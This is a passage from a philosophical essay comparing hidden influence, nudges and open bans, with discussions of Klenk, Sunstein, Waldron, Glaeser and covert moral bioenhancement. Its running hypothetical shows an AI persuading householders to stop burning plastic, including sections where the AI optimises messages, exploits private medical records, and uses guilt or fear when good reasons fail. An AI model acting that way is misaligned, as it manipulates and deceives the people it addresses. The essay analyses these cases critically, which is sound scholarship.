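The nutrition label does well under all of these theories. It isn't entirely neutral, since a list of nutrients draws shoppers' attention to health rather than taste, but they can see what it is for. The surgeon's survival rate does worst, although it is true and informs the patient. On the intervention ladder, information is two rungs below a default. Under most of these theories, though, the surgeon's statement would be more manipulative than a well-explained default pension scheme, so the ladder is a poor guide to which measures are manipulative.

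Other true statements have the same problem. Minnesota once encouraged people to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% of Minnesotans already did. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed it, because the purpose may have been hidden. They are much less critical of nudges in general. They think a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability, but that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are open and help correct people's weaknesses.

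### If some framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often point out that nobody can present a choice neutrally. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death, and if he mentions both, one has to come first. A canteen has to put some food at eye level. If people will be influenced in some such way whatever anyone does, these defenders ask, why would it be manipulative to choose a helpful influence?

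The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He notices a rival for the same job near the door and bumps him out onto the platform just as the doors close. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones's push.

Jones is selfish and harms his rival, so comparing a canteen manager to him is unfair. But the reply still works if Jones is kind. Suppose he pushes the other man out because he knows the man is about to miss his stop. He could have said "This is your stop", and the crowding doesn't explain why he didn't. So the story shows that the defence is insufficient, though not that every deliberate frame is wrong. The surgeon has to use some words, but he doesn't have to choose them for their effect on the patient's consent. He could give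 her both figures and ask what worries her.

The defence is even weaker for the AI trying to get 1,000 people to stop burning plastic. The AI has to open each conversation somehow, but it doesn't have to test hundreds of opening lines and keep whichever one gets the most people to stop. And while a canteen needs shelves, nobody has to send an AI to talk to 1,000 households.

### Do nudges give reasons?

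A post on the ethics blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre describes two ways of getting a friend to save more for her retirement. You could work through the effects of compound interest with her, or you could change the default on her pension form. The usual complaint about changing the default is that it bypasses her reason, whereas explaining compound interest gives her reasons to save.

In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the complaint that nudges bypass reasoning. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, conscious thinking. Both friends and critics of nudging tend to assume that only the slow kind is intelligent, but Levy disagrees. He counts a mental process as reasoning if its proper function is to make us more or less inclined to do or believe something according to how strong the reasons are. Even a fast process that we don't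 notice can have this function. He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to processes of this kind, and that refusing to nudge people can threaten their autonomy by withholding good reasons from them.

Ballot papers are a hard case. Candidates at the top of the list get a small advantage. In Australia, where everyone has to vote and number all the candidates, one estimate puts the "donkey vote" of people who simply number them from top to bottom at 0.7%. When officials draw the order by lot, a high place is no evidence of quality. Levy argues that the process behind the effect may still be a reasoning process, because it may have the function of tracking reasons even if it goes wrong when a cue isn't a reason.

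This is a strong defence of the pension default. A new worker who knows nothing about pensions may take the default as advice from someone who has looked into them, and following such advice is often sensible. It is less clear that putting fruit at eye level gives diners a reason to choose it, unless they can infer from its position that the canteen recommends it.

If a default is a kind of advice, as this defence holds, it can also be dishonest advice, as it would be if the employer chose the scheme that paid it the largest commission. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well when someone nudges them, but sees a different danger in this, because the designer of a nudge can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. This is close to what Renzo means by exploiting reason, and it applies to argument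 as much as to nudges.

### Can a good argument be disrespectful?

George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, although philosophers usually treat rational persuasion as the standard of respectful influence. He thinks it can fail to respect her as someone able to run her own life. This can happen when the persuader acts for her good because he doesn't trust her to find or weigh the evidence herself, and when his reasons get in the way of her own thinking.

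Suppose a householder has just begun to read about plastic fumes, and before she finishes the first article, the AI gives her a complete and accurate case for stopping. It puts her under no pressure, and it isn't obviously a manipulator under any of the theories in the table. But it has taken over an inquiry that she was handling perfectly well herself. She would have welcomed the same case a week later, or if she had asked for it.

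Tsai's point applies only when the persuader is arguing for the listener's own good. Smoke from burning plastic also reaches the neighbours, who have every right to put their case to her before she has finished her reading. An AI that speaks on their behalf has a better justification for interrupting her than one that argues for the sake of her health.

Robin McKenna's *Persuasion and Intellectual Autonomy* (2021) considers how to persuade people who reject climate science, when repeating the evidence often fails. Communicators may do better if they frame the evidence to suit an audience's values, for example by presenting clean energy to conservatives as a business opportunity. McKenna is sympathetic to such methods, though one might think they fail to respect people's intellectual autonomy, their ability to think for themselves. It seems too strict to demand that everyone hear the evidence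 in the form most likely to put them off. But a frame leaves someone better able to disagree only if it gets her to look at the evidence, rather than to agree without looking.

*Online manipulation: Charting the field* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses a more extreme case from Moti Gorin. A politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office. Gorin thinks she manipulates the voters even though they respond rationally to good arguments for a true conclusion. This is debatable, because if she goes on to protect the environment, the voters have got what they wanted for the reasons they had. Her indifference is then mainly a reason to worry about what she might do when their interests and hers diverge.

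### A persuader without intentions

Most accounts of manipulation mention the manipulator's intentions, and it is unclear whether an AI has any. Marcia Baron imagines someone apologising for having manipulated you and saying she didn't realise she was doing it. The apology sounds strange, which suggests that people manipulate on purpose. But Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting a person to do what you want while being reckless about how, even without a deliberate plan to lead them astray.

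An algorithm could try out different messages and notifications on a website's users and keep whichever ones win the most votes for a candidate. It could easily settle on messages that we would call manipulative if a campaign manager had written them. Sven Nyholm calls this kind of influence "manipulation-like". In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing our concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do.

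If we simply delete intention from the definition of manipulation, we may count innocent people as manipulators. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a man called Daniel, in whom another person sets off a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The influence is direct and bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues hope to develop a definition that covers the algorithm but not cases like Daniel's.

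In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. He argues that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Since technology can make injustice possible, it can manipulate us whether or not it has a mind.

Intention matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether a conversation is more restrictive than a ban. If an AI fills a householder with needless dread, the dread clouds her thinking whether or not anyone intended it. Officials also chose to send the AI to her door, and they can be careless about how it persuades, even if the AI can't be.

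### An AI that says only true things

An AI that never lies to the 1,000 people might still manipulate them, depending on the theory of manipulation. Truthfulness helps most against trickery, because it rules out outright lies, but the AI could still cause misplaced feelings or attention. A true story about one badly burned child could leave a father far more frightened of garden fires than the risk justifies.

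The AI can pressure someone even by telling the truth. It might accurately tell a woman every evening that the old man next door is disappointed in her. If she agrees at midnight to stop, against her better judgement and only to end the conversation, she has also made the kind of mistake that Noggle has in mind. Renzo would ask whether the AI meant her to stop for the wrong reason, such as shame, when her good reason to stop is the fumes.

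If manipulation means bypassing reason, most of these conversations would not count as manipulation, since people think throughout them. For Susser and colleagues, what people know about the AI would matter. A householder should at least be able to tell that it is trying to get her to stop, and perhaps roughly how it works. If it brings up asthma because it has found her son's prescriptions, and she takes this for a coincidence, part of the influence is hidden even though everything it says is true. Telling her about the prescriptions would reveal that influence, but might not make her any less afraid. On Cohen's view, each of these features would make the conversation more like the clear cases of manipulation, but no single one would be decisive.

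Klenk's account is the most demanding. Suppose there are two truthful AIs. One chooses its remarks because they show people why the fumes matter, and the other because they are the most likely to make people stop. Most householders respond to good reasons, so the two AIs might use exactly the same words in most conversations, but on Klenk's account the second would still be acting manipulatively. The difference would show up with people who hear the good reasons and remain unconvinced, because the first AI would leave them alone and the second would start talking about the neighbours.

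## Can hidden influence be worse than an open ban?

On Klenk's account and several others, the AI is manipulating people when its good reasons fail to persuade them and it starts talking about the neighbours. That doesn't mean the council should have banned garden fires instead. A ban threatens people with a fine, and it covers the 40 remote farms as much as everyone else.

People who think hidden influence is worse than an open ban could mean three things. They could mean it is sometimes worse, which a single convincing case would prove. They could mean it is typically worse, so an official choosing between ordinary measures should expect the ban to be milder. Or they could mean it is worse in kind, so any secret influence is worse than any open ban, whatever is at stake.

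Hidden influence is sometimes worse than an open ban, but not always. Suppose a council can either fine people £20 for a garden fire or have an AI spend a year secretly teaching a woman to value her neighbours' approval above everything else. She gives up fires, but also her religion and half her friends. The fine is clearly milder. Now suppose a government can either jail people for eating crisps or have canteen managers quietly move the crisps to the bottom shelf. Hardly anyone would prefer the prison sentences.

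The crisps example doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim about kinds. Perhaps hidden influence always involves a wrong that open bans don't, but a ban with a harsh enough penalty can still be worse overall. To test this, and the claim about typical cases, we should compare cases with roughly equal stakes, such as a £200 fine for garden fires and a hidden influence that stops about as many of them. Most philosophers who have made this kind of comparison wrote about nudges. Many nudges aren't hidden, and the objections to those tend to be weaker.

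### Obeying a law you disagree with

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch compare a driver who wears her seat belt only because the law requires it with an imaginary man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. Collins quotes them in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* as saying that the driver has still chosen to wear the belt, though from fewer options, and that the man's case is different. Thaler and Sunstein describe their paternalism as weak and nonintrusive, but Hausman and Welch find it "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces people's control over their own evaluations.

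Much depends on how far the influence removes a person's control. The imaginary toothbrusher has lost all control over his decision, while a worker who is automatically enrolled in a pension scheme and gets a letter explaining how to leave has lost very little. So the argument supports the claim that hidden influence is sometimes worse than a ban, because a strong enough influence would take more from people than a seat-belt law does. But it doesn't show how many influences are that strong.

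Defenders of nudging often answer that nudges only help people do what they would want to do if they thought clearly. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this standard conflicts with the finding in behavioural economics that people don't have a stable ranking of their alternatives. If a householder has no settled view about garden fires, an official can't claim to be restoring one, but it is also harder to say what the official has overridden.

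Zoido-Oses, in *The problem with nudge policies is that they threaten our freedom*, makes a political case for open coercion. Citizens of a democracy already let the state coerce them, for example by threatening parents with jail if they don't send their children to school. She thinks citizens can accept this because they can refuse to comply. Parents can imagine a school policy so bad that going to jail would be the right thing to do. If the state nudged them into complying, they might never refuse, because they can't control which nudges they meet or how those nudges affect them. Zoido-Oses is therefore worried about losing the freedom to act well, which is easier to defend than the freedom to make mistakes.

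She also imagines a "super-nudge" that works on everybody, and argues that ordinary nudges are no different, since they are completely effective on the people they work on. That argument would apply equally to Euclid's proofs, which are completely effective on the people they convince, but her point about dissent doesn't depend on it.

Bans punish dissent, which is a problem for the argument that they allow it. A farmer who lights a bonfire in protest at the ban is fined £200, and if he won't pay, the council will eventually use force to collect the money. If the council changes a default instead, he can opt out by filling in a form. Anyone who knows about a nudge can usually dissent from it more easily than from a ban. The ban protects dissent better only for people who haven't noticed the influence, because they don't know there is anything to object to. Zoido-Oses herself accepts that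 nudges don't necessarily remove the right to dissent, and suggests that laws or expert committees could control their use.

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies to critics that people keep their full agency because nudges don't compromise freedom of choice. This seems right about the pension letter. But when applied to the subliminal message, the reply assumes that a person who keeps all his options also keeps control of his decision, which is what Hausman and Welch deny.

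### Who the penalty falls on

Nudges can also require penalties. In a 2014 review of Sunstein's work in The New York Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron imagines a world in which every customer who orders a soda gets a medium cup unless she insists on a large one. Restaurants profit from large sodas, so somebody would have to make them serve the medium by default. A gentle policy for customers may therefore require strict regulation of retailers. The state still threatens someone, but most people would mind this less because the target is a company.

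An open ban could also target companies. Verfassungsblog's *Nudging and human dignity* (2015) criticises Sunstein for listing fourteen ways to get people to stop smoking without mentioning a ban on manufacturing cigarettes. It argues that regulating a manufacturer to prevent harm hardly raises a worry about paternalism. Our council might likewise stop shops from selling garden incinerators. Householders would still have fewer options, but nobody would fine them or interfere with their thinking.

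Sarah Conly defends open compulsion on different grounds. According to First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*, which quotes Sunstein's review of her book, she thinks Mill's view of people's competence can't be trusted because people are too fat, too much in debt and save too little. She wants governments to go far beyond nudges, and to decide by costs and benefits instead of abstract claims about the value of choice. That is a good reason to prefer a ban when nudges fail, but not when a hidden influence works. An AI that got 990 of the 1,000 people to stop would seem to do better than a fine on a cost-benefit test, unless we count the manipulation itself as a cost.

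### Noticing when officials go too far

In *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), the economist Edward Glaeser gives seven arguments against what he calls soft paternalism, meaning government policies that change behaviour without changing people's options. He concentrates on policies that change beliefs. Several of his arguments concern abuse.

Anyone can find out how large a cigarette tax is or whether an activity is illegal, and legislators can limit such measures in advance. Persuasive messages, however, have to be inventive and suit the occasion, so it is hard to write a rule that limits them or to tell whether an official has broken it.

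Bans also create opponents, who help restrain the people who impose them. Drinkers were eager to get rid of Prohibition, and a politician who wants to regulate tobacco has to think about smokers' votes. By contrast, a successful campaign against smoking makes anti-smoking politicians more popular, even if it has frightened people far more than it should. A government department that has learned to change beliefs on one subject can also use the skill on others. Glaeser mentions the American columnist Armstrong Williams, who received public relations money from the Department of Education and regularly promoted the president's devotion to schools.

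Little of Glaeser's argument depends on secrecy. His main example is the American government's warnings about cigarettes, which everyone could read. Most of his argument would therefore apply to an AI that openly said it wanted people to stop burning plastic, though secrecy would make the monitoring problem worse.

He also questions whether people can simply ignore soft measures. Like a tax, a campaign that makes smoking seem shameful leaves people who keep smoking worse off, because they enjoy it less, but it raises no money. The campaign can also teach everyone else to despise smokers. Similarly, one of the 40 farmers might resist everything the AI said and pay no fine, but his neighbours might still stop speaking to him.

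Soft measures also don't reliably replace hard ones. Americans smoked an average of 2,768 cigarettes each in 1963 and 1,320 in 2004. Glaeser doesn't attribute the whole decline to the warnings, but notes that tobacco taxes hardly changed in the early years. As people came to think worse of smoking, they became more willing to tax and regulate it. If the AI turns 990 people against garden fires, the other ten may well face a ban anyway.

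*Power to Nudge* adds the republican worry about domination. If neither individuals nor democratic institutions can properly control nudges, wide power to nudge gives a government more uncontrolled power over its citizens.

These are reasons to think that soft influence is typically easier to abuse than a ban, but they don't show that any particular soft influence is worse. Glaeser claims only that soft paternalism could be worse than hard paternalism. Some evidence about practice comes from Britain, where a House of Lords committee investigated the government's use of nudging in 2010 and 2011. A Verfassungsblog essay treats the committee's report as evidence that nudging had diverted the government from more effective measures and left less room for public debate. This evidence covers one country in the early years of the policy, and the essay is openly hostile to nudging.

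The history of bans is also discouraging. As Glaeser notes, governments have attacked homosexuality for centuries, often claiming to act for people's own good. Everyone could see the laws against homosexuality, but they lasted a long time because the people they harmed were a minority, as the 40 farms are.

### Operating people

Waldron's deeper worry, beyond abuse, is that even a well-meant nudge can threaten a person's self-respect. If a worker is too lazy to think about retirement, a pension default uses her laziness to produce a good result instead of teaching her to think. The designers want what is best for her, so they aren't using her merely for their own purposes, but Waldron thinks they still treat her capacity to choose as a mere tool for getting her what she needs.

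He shows how officials can do this with true statements. American adults report driving drunk about 112 million times a year, and in 2010 crashes involving drunk drivers killed 10,228 people, or about one for every 11,000 of those journeys. Officials prefer to say that alcohol is responsible for 31% of traffic deaths, and they choose that figure for its effect on drivers. It is also true, and much more alarming, but a driver can learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous his own journey would be.

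Claudia Mills makes the same complaint about manipulators in general. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she says they treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Kantian philosophers think we owe it to other people to reason with them instead. Renzo thinks that exploiting someone's reason uses her as a means, even when the manipulator wants to make her happy, because he is still imposing an end on her.

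These arguments come closest to showing that manipulation involves a wrong of its own. But a fine also steers behaviour. The council's £200 fine for burning plastic works if the householder decides that burning it isn't worth the money, even if she never understands what is wrong with the fumes. Kantians object to coercion as well as to deceit, so an appeal to Kant isn't enough to show which is worse.

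One advantage of the ban is that the fine gives her a real reason to stop, since she would lose the money, and she knows who gave her that reason and why. A groundless feeling of guilt gives her no such reason. This advantage is large if the alternative is a lie or a false alarm, but small if it is fruit at eye level, which misleads diners about very little.

Waldron finds Sunstein's proposals sensible when he considers them one at a time, and he doesn't claim that nudges are worse than bans. But he dislikes "nudge-world", in which officials and salesmen arrange almost every choice he makes, and he would rather they made him a better chooser. In Due Course's *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism* calls this an "Enlightenment 1.0" position that we need to get away from. That criticism has some merit, because nobody can think hard about every lunch, and a woman who sets up an automatic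 payment into her savings isn't demeaning herself. But she might well feel differently if she discovered that someone else had set it up.

People seem to care about how a good deed comes about. Verfassungsblog cites a British government taskforce that in 2008 advised against making organ donation the default. Recipients had told the taskforce that they needed to know that donors and their families had given the organs freely. This counts against a hidden nudge, but at least as much against compulsion, because an organ that the state took by law would be even less of a gift.

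### Is it the manipulation that is wrong?

Several philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in the special way Mills and Renzo think it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments by Sarah Buss against tying manipulation closely to autonomy. One is that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. The other is that an autonomous person wouldn't refuse all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Courtship, for example, involves a lot of manipulation.

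An obvious response is that someone with false beliefs is less able to get what she wants, even if she still makes her own choices. It seems natural to call that a loss of autonomy. The manipulation in courtship that an autonomous person would welcome may not be the wrongful kind.

Buss's first argument also gives less support than it might seem to for ranking nudges as less restrictive than bans. A driver who obeys a seat belt law has made a choice, just as a manipulated person has. If autonomy requires only making a choice, neither the law nor the manipulator undermines it, and we would have to compare them in some other way.

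Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself. When it is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right. Suppose the AI reads a householder's medical records to find out what will frighten her. On Gibert's view, the AI wrongs her by invading her privacy, and the manipulation is not a further wrong. If Gibert is right, hidden influence can't be worse in kind than a ban.

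Her view works well for the medical records and less well for the father in Barnhill's example, who used guilt to make his daughter cancel her trip. It isn't clear which of the daughter's other rights he infringed. Perhaps she has a right to mental integrity, or simply a right not to be manipulated. But if it is only a right against manipulation, then the manipulation itself explains why he wronged her. Sunstein, who defends nudges, now proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, including by AI, so one can evidently defend nudges without defending hidden influence.

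Noggle's view, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, also counts against a difference in kind. A trick that makes someone buy the wrong soup would then be a minor matter, much less serious than a large fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether this does justice to how people feel when they discover that someone has manipulated them, since many feel violated. That feeling is some evidence of a wrong beyond the mistake, though people also feel violated when they discover a trivial lie, and the feeling sometimes passes quickly.

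Gibert's argument also shows that how wrong a measure is differs from how much it restricts people. Reading someone's medical records may be so wrong that a council should never do it, even if the conversation that follows barely limits her freedom. We would then reject the conversation because it violates her privacy, before comparing it with a ban under the least restrictive means rule. Some objections to manipulation may likewise show that it is wrong without showing that it is restrictive. The objections that bear directly on restrictiveness are that manipulation reduces people's control over their decisions and puts them under a power they can't check.

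### Changing the stakes

Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this isn't wrong on balance, although another way would have been better. The manipulation may even support her autonomy, since leaving was her own decision.

Now suppose Irving's only alternative is to lock her in her flat for a week. He would do this openly, without interfering with her judgement, and she could argue with him through the door. Locking her in still seems worse than manipulating her. So being open isn't enough to make a measure milder than a hidden one with the same purpose.

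The answer can change depending on how Irving influences her. Suppose he gets her to stay away from her partner by convincing her that she is a hopeless judge of people and should let him make her decisions. She is safe from her partner, but she now defers to Irving about her job and her friends, and she no longer trusts the doubts that might have led her to object. Locking her in for a week might well harm her less, since the confinement would end and she would know what he had done.

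These two cases differ in how far the influence spreads beyond the decision at hand, how long it lasts, and whether it weakens the abilities she would need to notice and undo it. A ban on garden fires is usually limited in these ways, since it covers only garden fires and people who hate it can still say so. A hidden influence may or may not be as limited, and an observer often can't tell.

Most everyday hidden influence is probably limited. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber tried to keep drivers on the road by telling those about to log off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. The message exploits people's fondness for reaching goals, even arbitrary ones. An order to work another hour or lose their accounts would have been more open, but a tired driver would probably prefer the message. Susser and colleagues also think that autonomy matters more in political decisions than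 in consumer ones, and that threats to political autonomy need a stronger response. Hidden influence on someone's vote may be worse than an open rule about campaign posters, even if hidden influence on her choice of snack is better than a ban on crisps.

If we count every everyday influence, such as a shop shelf or a phone notification, it seems wrong to say that hidden influence is typically worse than a ban. The claim is much more plausible for influence that changes people's values or their trust in their own judgement. It is also more plausible when nobody can inspect what the influencer is doing, because people then can't tell whether the influence is limited.

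### What people say they prefer

One could also ask people which they would rather have. *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2018) reports online experiments with undergraduates in Germany, Israel and the United States. One experiment asked 1,117 of them about a workplace savings scheme. Some could choose whether to join, while others learned that the government had required their employer to enrol them unless they opted out. In another, 299 students considered two ways for the government to get people to eat healthier food in workplace canteens. It could require green labels on healthy dishes or background music that unconsciously put people off unhealthy ones.

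| Share of students who... | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| disliked the government's savings default | 53% | 28% | 42% |
| would join the scheme if the government weren't involved | 74% | 79% | 78% |
| would stay in if the government had them enrolled | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| disliked the government's music | 35% | 45% | 31% |
| would accept a less effective label to avoid the music | 61% | 67% | 55% |

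Almost nobody disliked the labels, but more students opposed the music, which had the same goal, so they seem to have objected to the method. Fewer students stayed in the savings scheme when the government enrolled them than joined when they were free to choose, which suggests that some were protesting. But these choices were hypothetical, and a student who clicks "opt out" on a screen might never complete the paperwork in real life.

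The experiments don't show that people would rather have a ban. Arad and Rubinstein compared students' views of a smartphone app that gave nutritional information with their views of three policies: a tax on very fatty restaurant food, a ban on serving it on Wednesdays, and a rule that restaurants must list healthy dishes first. Between 21% and 37% of the students preferred the app to the menu rule even if the app worked less well. No student chose directly between the menu rule and the ban.

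Arad and Rubinstein summarise other surveys that found more support for nudges. Sunstein found that majorities of a representative American sample approved of a range of popular nudges. Hagman and colleagues found that respondents in Sweden and the United States generally accepted nudges, although most also considered them intrusive. Jung and Mellers found that Americans tended to prefer nudges that work through conscious thought, such as information, to nudges such as defaults.

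Approval is useful evidence about what people mind, but it can't settle whether a hidden influence is worse than a ban. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that Americans' support for a nudge depended largely on which party had proposed it and whether its goal was liberal or conservative, and neither has much to do with whether the nudge is manipulative. People can also approve of a measure and still have a moral objection to it. Between 43% and 58% of the students who didn't oppose the music still agreed that the government shouldn't influence people's personal decisions without their knowledge.

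A majority can also approve of something that wrongs a minority. If 960 householders were happy for the AI to use hidden pressure on everyone, the 40 farmers would still have a complaint. And if Glaeser is right that successful persuasion builds support for the persuader, the council should ask people what they think of the AI before it talks to them, because its persuasion may influence their answers afterwards.

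## Is secretly changing people's motives milder than compelling them?

A council can't ask householders about a measure that works only while they don't know about it, as it could about an AI that is going to talk to them. Philosophers have compared such secret measures with open compulsion in a debate about moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biological methods to improve people's moral motives. Nobody has a treatment that does this safely and reliably, but care homes sometimes give residents sedatives without telling them, and English judges have had to consider how that affects a person's freedom.

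### The God Machine

The philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a computer that stops people from deciding to commit atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, explain that it would monitor everyone's mental states and could change them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. If a man were about to decide, or had just decided, to murder someone, the machine would make him change his mind or forget the idea. It would prevent gross wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, but not petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing a greater evil.

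Persson and Savulescu compare the machine with the law. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their original argument that the law already leaves us unfree to commit serious crimes. They argued that the machine only makes those crimes impossible, and that the absence of victims outweighs any loss. They later accepted that the machine goes further, since a person can break a law and risk the punishment, but still thought it would leave people with extensive freedom. When their critic John Harris likened it to slavery, they replied that it was more like living under the laws of a decent state.

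Most people would indeed lose very little under the God Machine, since few of us ever want to torture anyone, and we would be much safer. But the comparison with the law matters more when the forbidden act isn't an atrocity. A remote farmer can defy a ban on garden fires and pay the fine. If someone extended the God Machine to garden fires, he would no longer want to light one, or would forget that he had meant to.

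### The locked room

Harris compares a person under the God Machine to someone who doesn't know that the room she is in is locked. She isn't free to leave, even if she is happy to stay. Persson and Savulescu reply that she still stays freely, because she decides exactly as she would if the door were unlocked.

They rely on an argument by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose your brain contains a mechanism that would take over if you were about to choose wrongly. You choose rightly for your own reasons, so it never does anything. You seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else, even though you couldn't have chosen otherwise.

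Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, points out that John Locke discussed a locked room centuries earlier. Locke thought the man inside stays voluntarily but lacks the "freedom to be gone". In one of Harris's own examples, officials secretly cancel your passport, and you never try to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case she needs it, the machine swaps the painkillers for sugar pills, and she dies without reaching for them. Harris thinks you and the woman have each lost a freedom, even though neither of you finds out.

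Both sides seem to be right about different things. Whether someone acts voluntarily and deserves praise for it may depend only on what actually went on in her mind, but whether she has an option depends on what would happen if she tried to take it. When we ask how restrictive a measure is, we are usually asking about her options, and Harris has the stronger argument on that question.

The reply also covers only the people whom the machine leaves alone. A would-be murderer whose mind it has changed refrains from killing because the machine intervened, not for his own reasons. So even if Frankfurt is right, his argument doesn't show that the people the machine stops are still free.

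*Better living through chemistry*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, uses Pettit's idea of domination to argue that the machine could make people unfree even if it never intervened. Harris had also asked who would regulate the machine, and Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review it. But they would permanently forbid some acts, such as torturing innocent people, and permanently permit others. If members of the assembly were about to vote to change one of these rules, they think the machine should change their minds too. They defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise to power.

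That makes the assembly a weak check. Its members could never be sure that they had reached a decision themselves, and a faulty machine might stop them from voting to repair it. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that ordinary people couldn't justifiably praise themselves or anyone else for refraining from gross wrongs, presumably because they, too, couldn't tell whether the machine had intervened.

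Persson and Savulescu (2016) say in *Enharrisment*, a further reply to Harris, that the God Machine does undermine freedom and isn't moral enhancement as they understand it. They add that it might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being. Their original paper had already allowed that the machine might involve some loss, so this concession is smaller than it may seem. But it means they can't recommend the machine as the less restrictive way to prevent murder. They have to argue, as people who defend prisons do, that preventing murder is worth the restriction.

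Persson and Savulescu distinguish the machine from a drug that strengthens sympathy. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* cites Thomas Douglas's definition of moral enhancement as something we can reasonably expect to give a person better motives. Someone who merely can't act on his immoral motives may still have them. According to Persson and Savulescu, a real enhancement would make people feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, such as another person's suffering. People could still do wrong, but they would be less inclined to.

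### Crutchfield's argument for secrecy

Would it be worse to give people such a drug secretly than to force it on them openly? The American philosopher Parker Crutchfield thinks it would be better. His argument in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019) has five steps:

1. Some catastrophes would either wipe out humanity or make life so bad that it wasn't worth living. Almost any cost is worth paying to prevent this "ultimate harm".
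2. Moral bioenhancement is necessary to prevent it, and a safe and effective version is available. Crutchfield assumes this for the sake of argument.
3. Everyone should therefore have to take it.
4. A compulsory programme to protect whole populations is a matter of public health. So we should judge it by the ethics of public health, which takes account of values such as utility, liberty and equality and asks for the least restrictive means.
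5. A secret programme does better by these standards than an open one.

Crutchfield concludes that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. He defends only this conditional claim, so a reader who finds secret enhancement unacceptable can accept the claim and infer that enhancement shouldn't be compulsory at all. In a later book, *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he argues that it should be both compulsory and secret.

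To defend the fifth step, he compares two ways of giving children the drug when they get their vaccinations. In the open programme, doctors tell the parents and note the drug in the child's medical record. In the secret one, they leave it out of the record, and only a handful of people know the programme exists.

He thinks the secret programme does better on utility because nobody can refuse a drug they haven't heard of, and because it spares people the distress of knowing that someone has altered their motives against their will. He thinks it also does better on equality and fairness because rich families can't avoid the drug by paying a penalty, and doctors who disapprove of it can't withhold it.

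Crutchfield argues that the drug restricts people's attitudes and behaviour equally in both programmes. But the open programme also has to deal with people who refuse, by taxing them, excluding them from parts of society or even imprisoning them. The secret programme needs none of this, so he considers it the less restrictive means. He adds that it is more likely to prevent ultimate harm, which matters for liberty because people who die lose all their liberties.

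Many readers will object that the secret programme violates people's autonomy. Crutchfield divides autonomy into independence from outside influence and authenticity, which means having desires and values that are one's own. He thinks that both programmes influence people from outside to the same degree, but that secrecy protects authenticity because a woman who doesn't know about the drug will find it easier to embrace her new motives as her own.

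He concedes that the open programme is more transparent and may do more for trust and solidarity. If people discovered the secret one, they might lose so much trust that society became unstable. But he thinks ultimate harm would destabilise society too, and that utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to moral philosophy than transparency, trust and solidarity.

### The objections

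Alexander Zambrano denies that this is a public health matter. Crutchfield's *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* reports his view that officials may restrict liberty to prevent harm only if they can specify the harm and how it will happen, and have direct evidence that it is imminent or would be without the measure. Zambrano thinks ultimate harm is too vague and distant to qualify. Crutchfield replies that these conditions would also rule out taxing tobacco, fluoridating water and isolating patients with a new and poorly understood disease. This seems right, although a programme to alter everyone's motives surely needs better evidence of danger than a tobacco tax does.

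Zambrano also argues that people who know about the drug can examine their new desires and accept or reject them. Crutchfield replies that the comparison assumes the drug works, and it wouldn't work if people could overcome its effects. Besides, knowing about an influence often doesn't help us resist it. For example, two identical grey squares on different backgrounds still look different after someone has explained the illusion.

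Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, agrees that finding out afterwards might not help. If you discovered that someone had manipulated you into wanting to help the people you love, you probably couldn't stop wanting to. But knowing beforehand does help, because only people who have heard of the programme can refuse to take part. Refusing may have serious consequences for them, but they can decide for themselves whether it is worth it.

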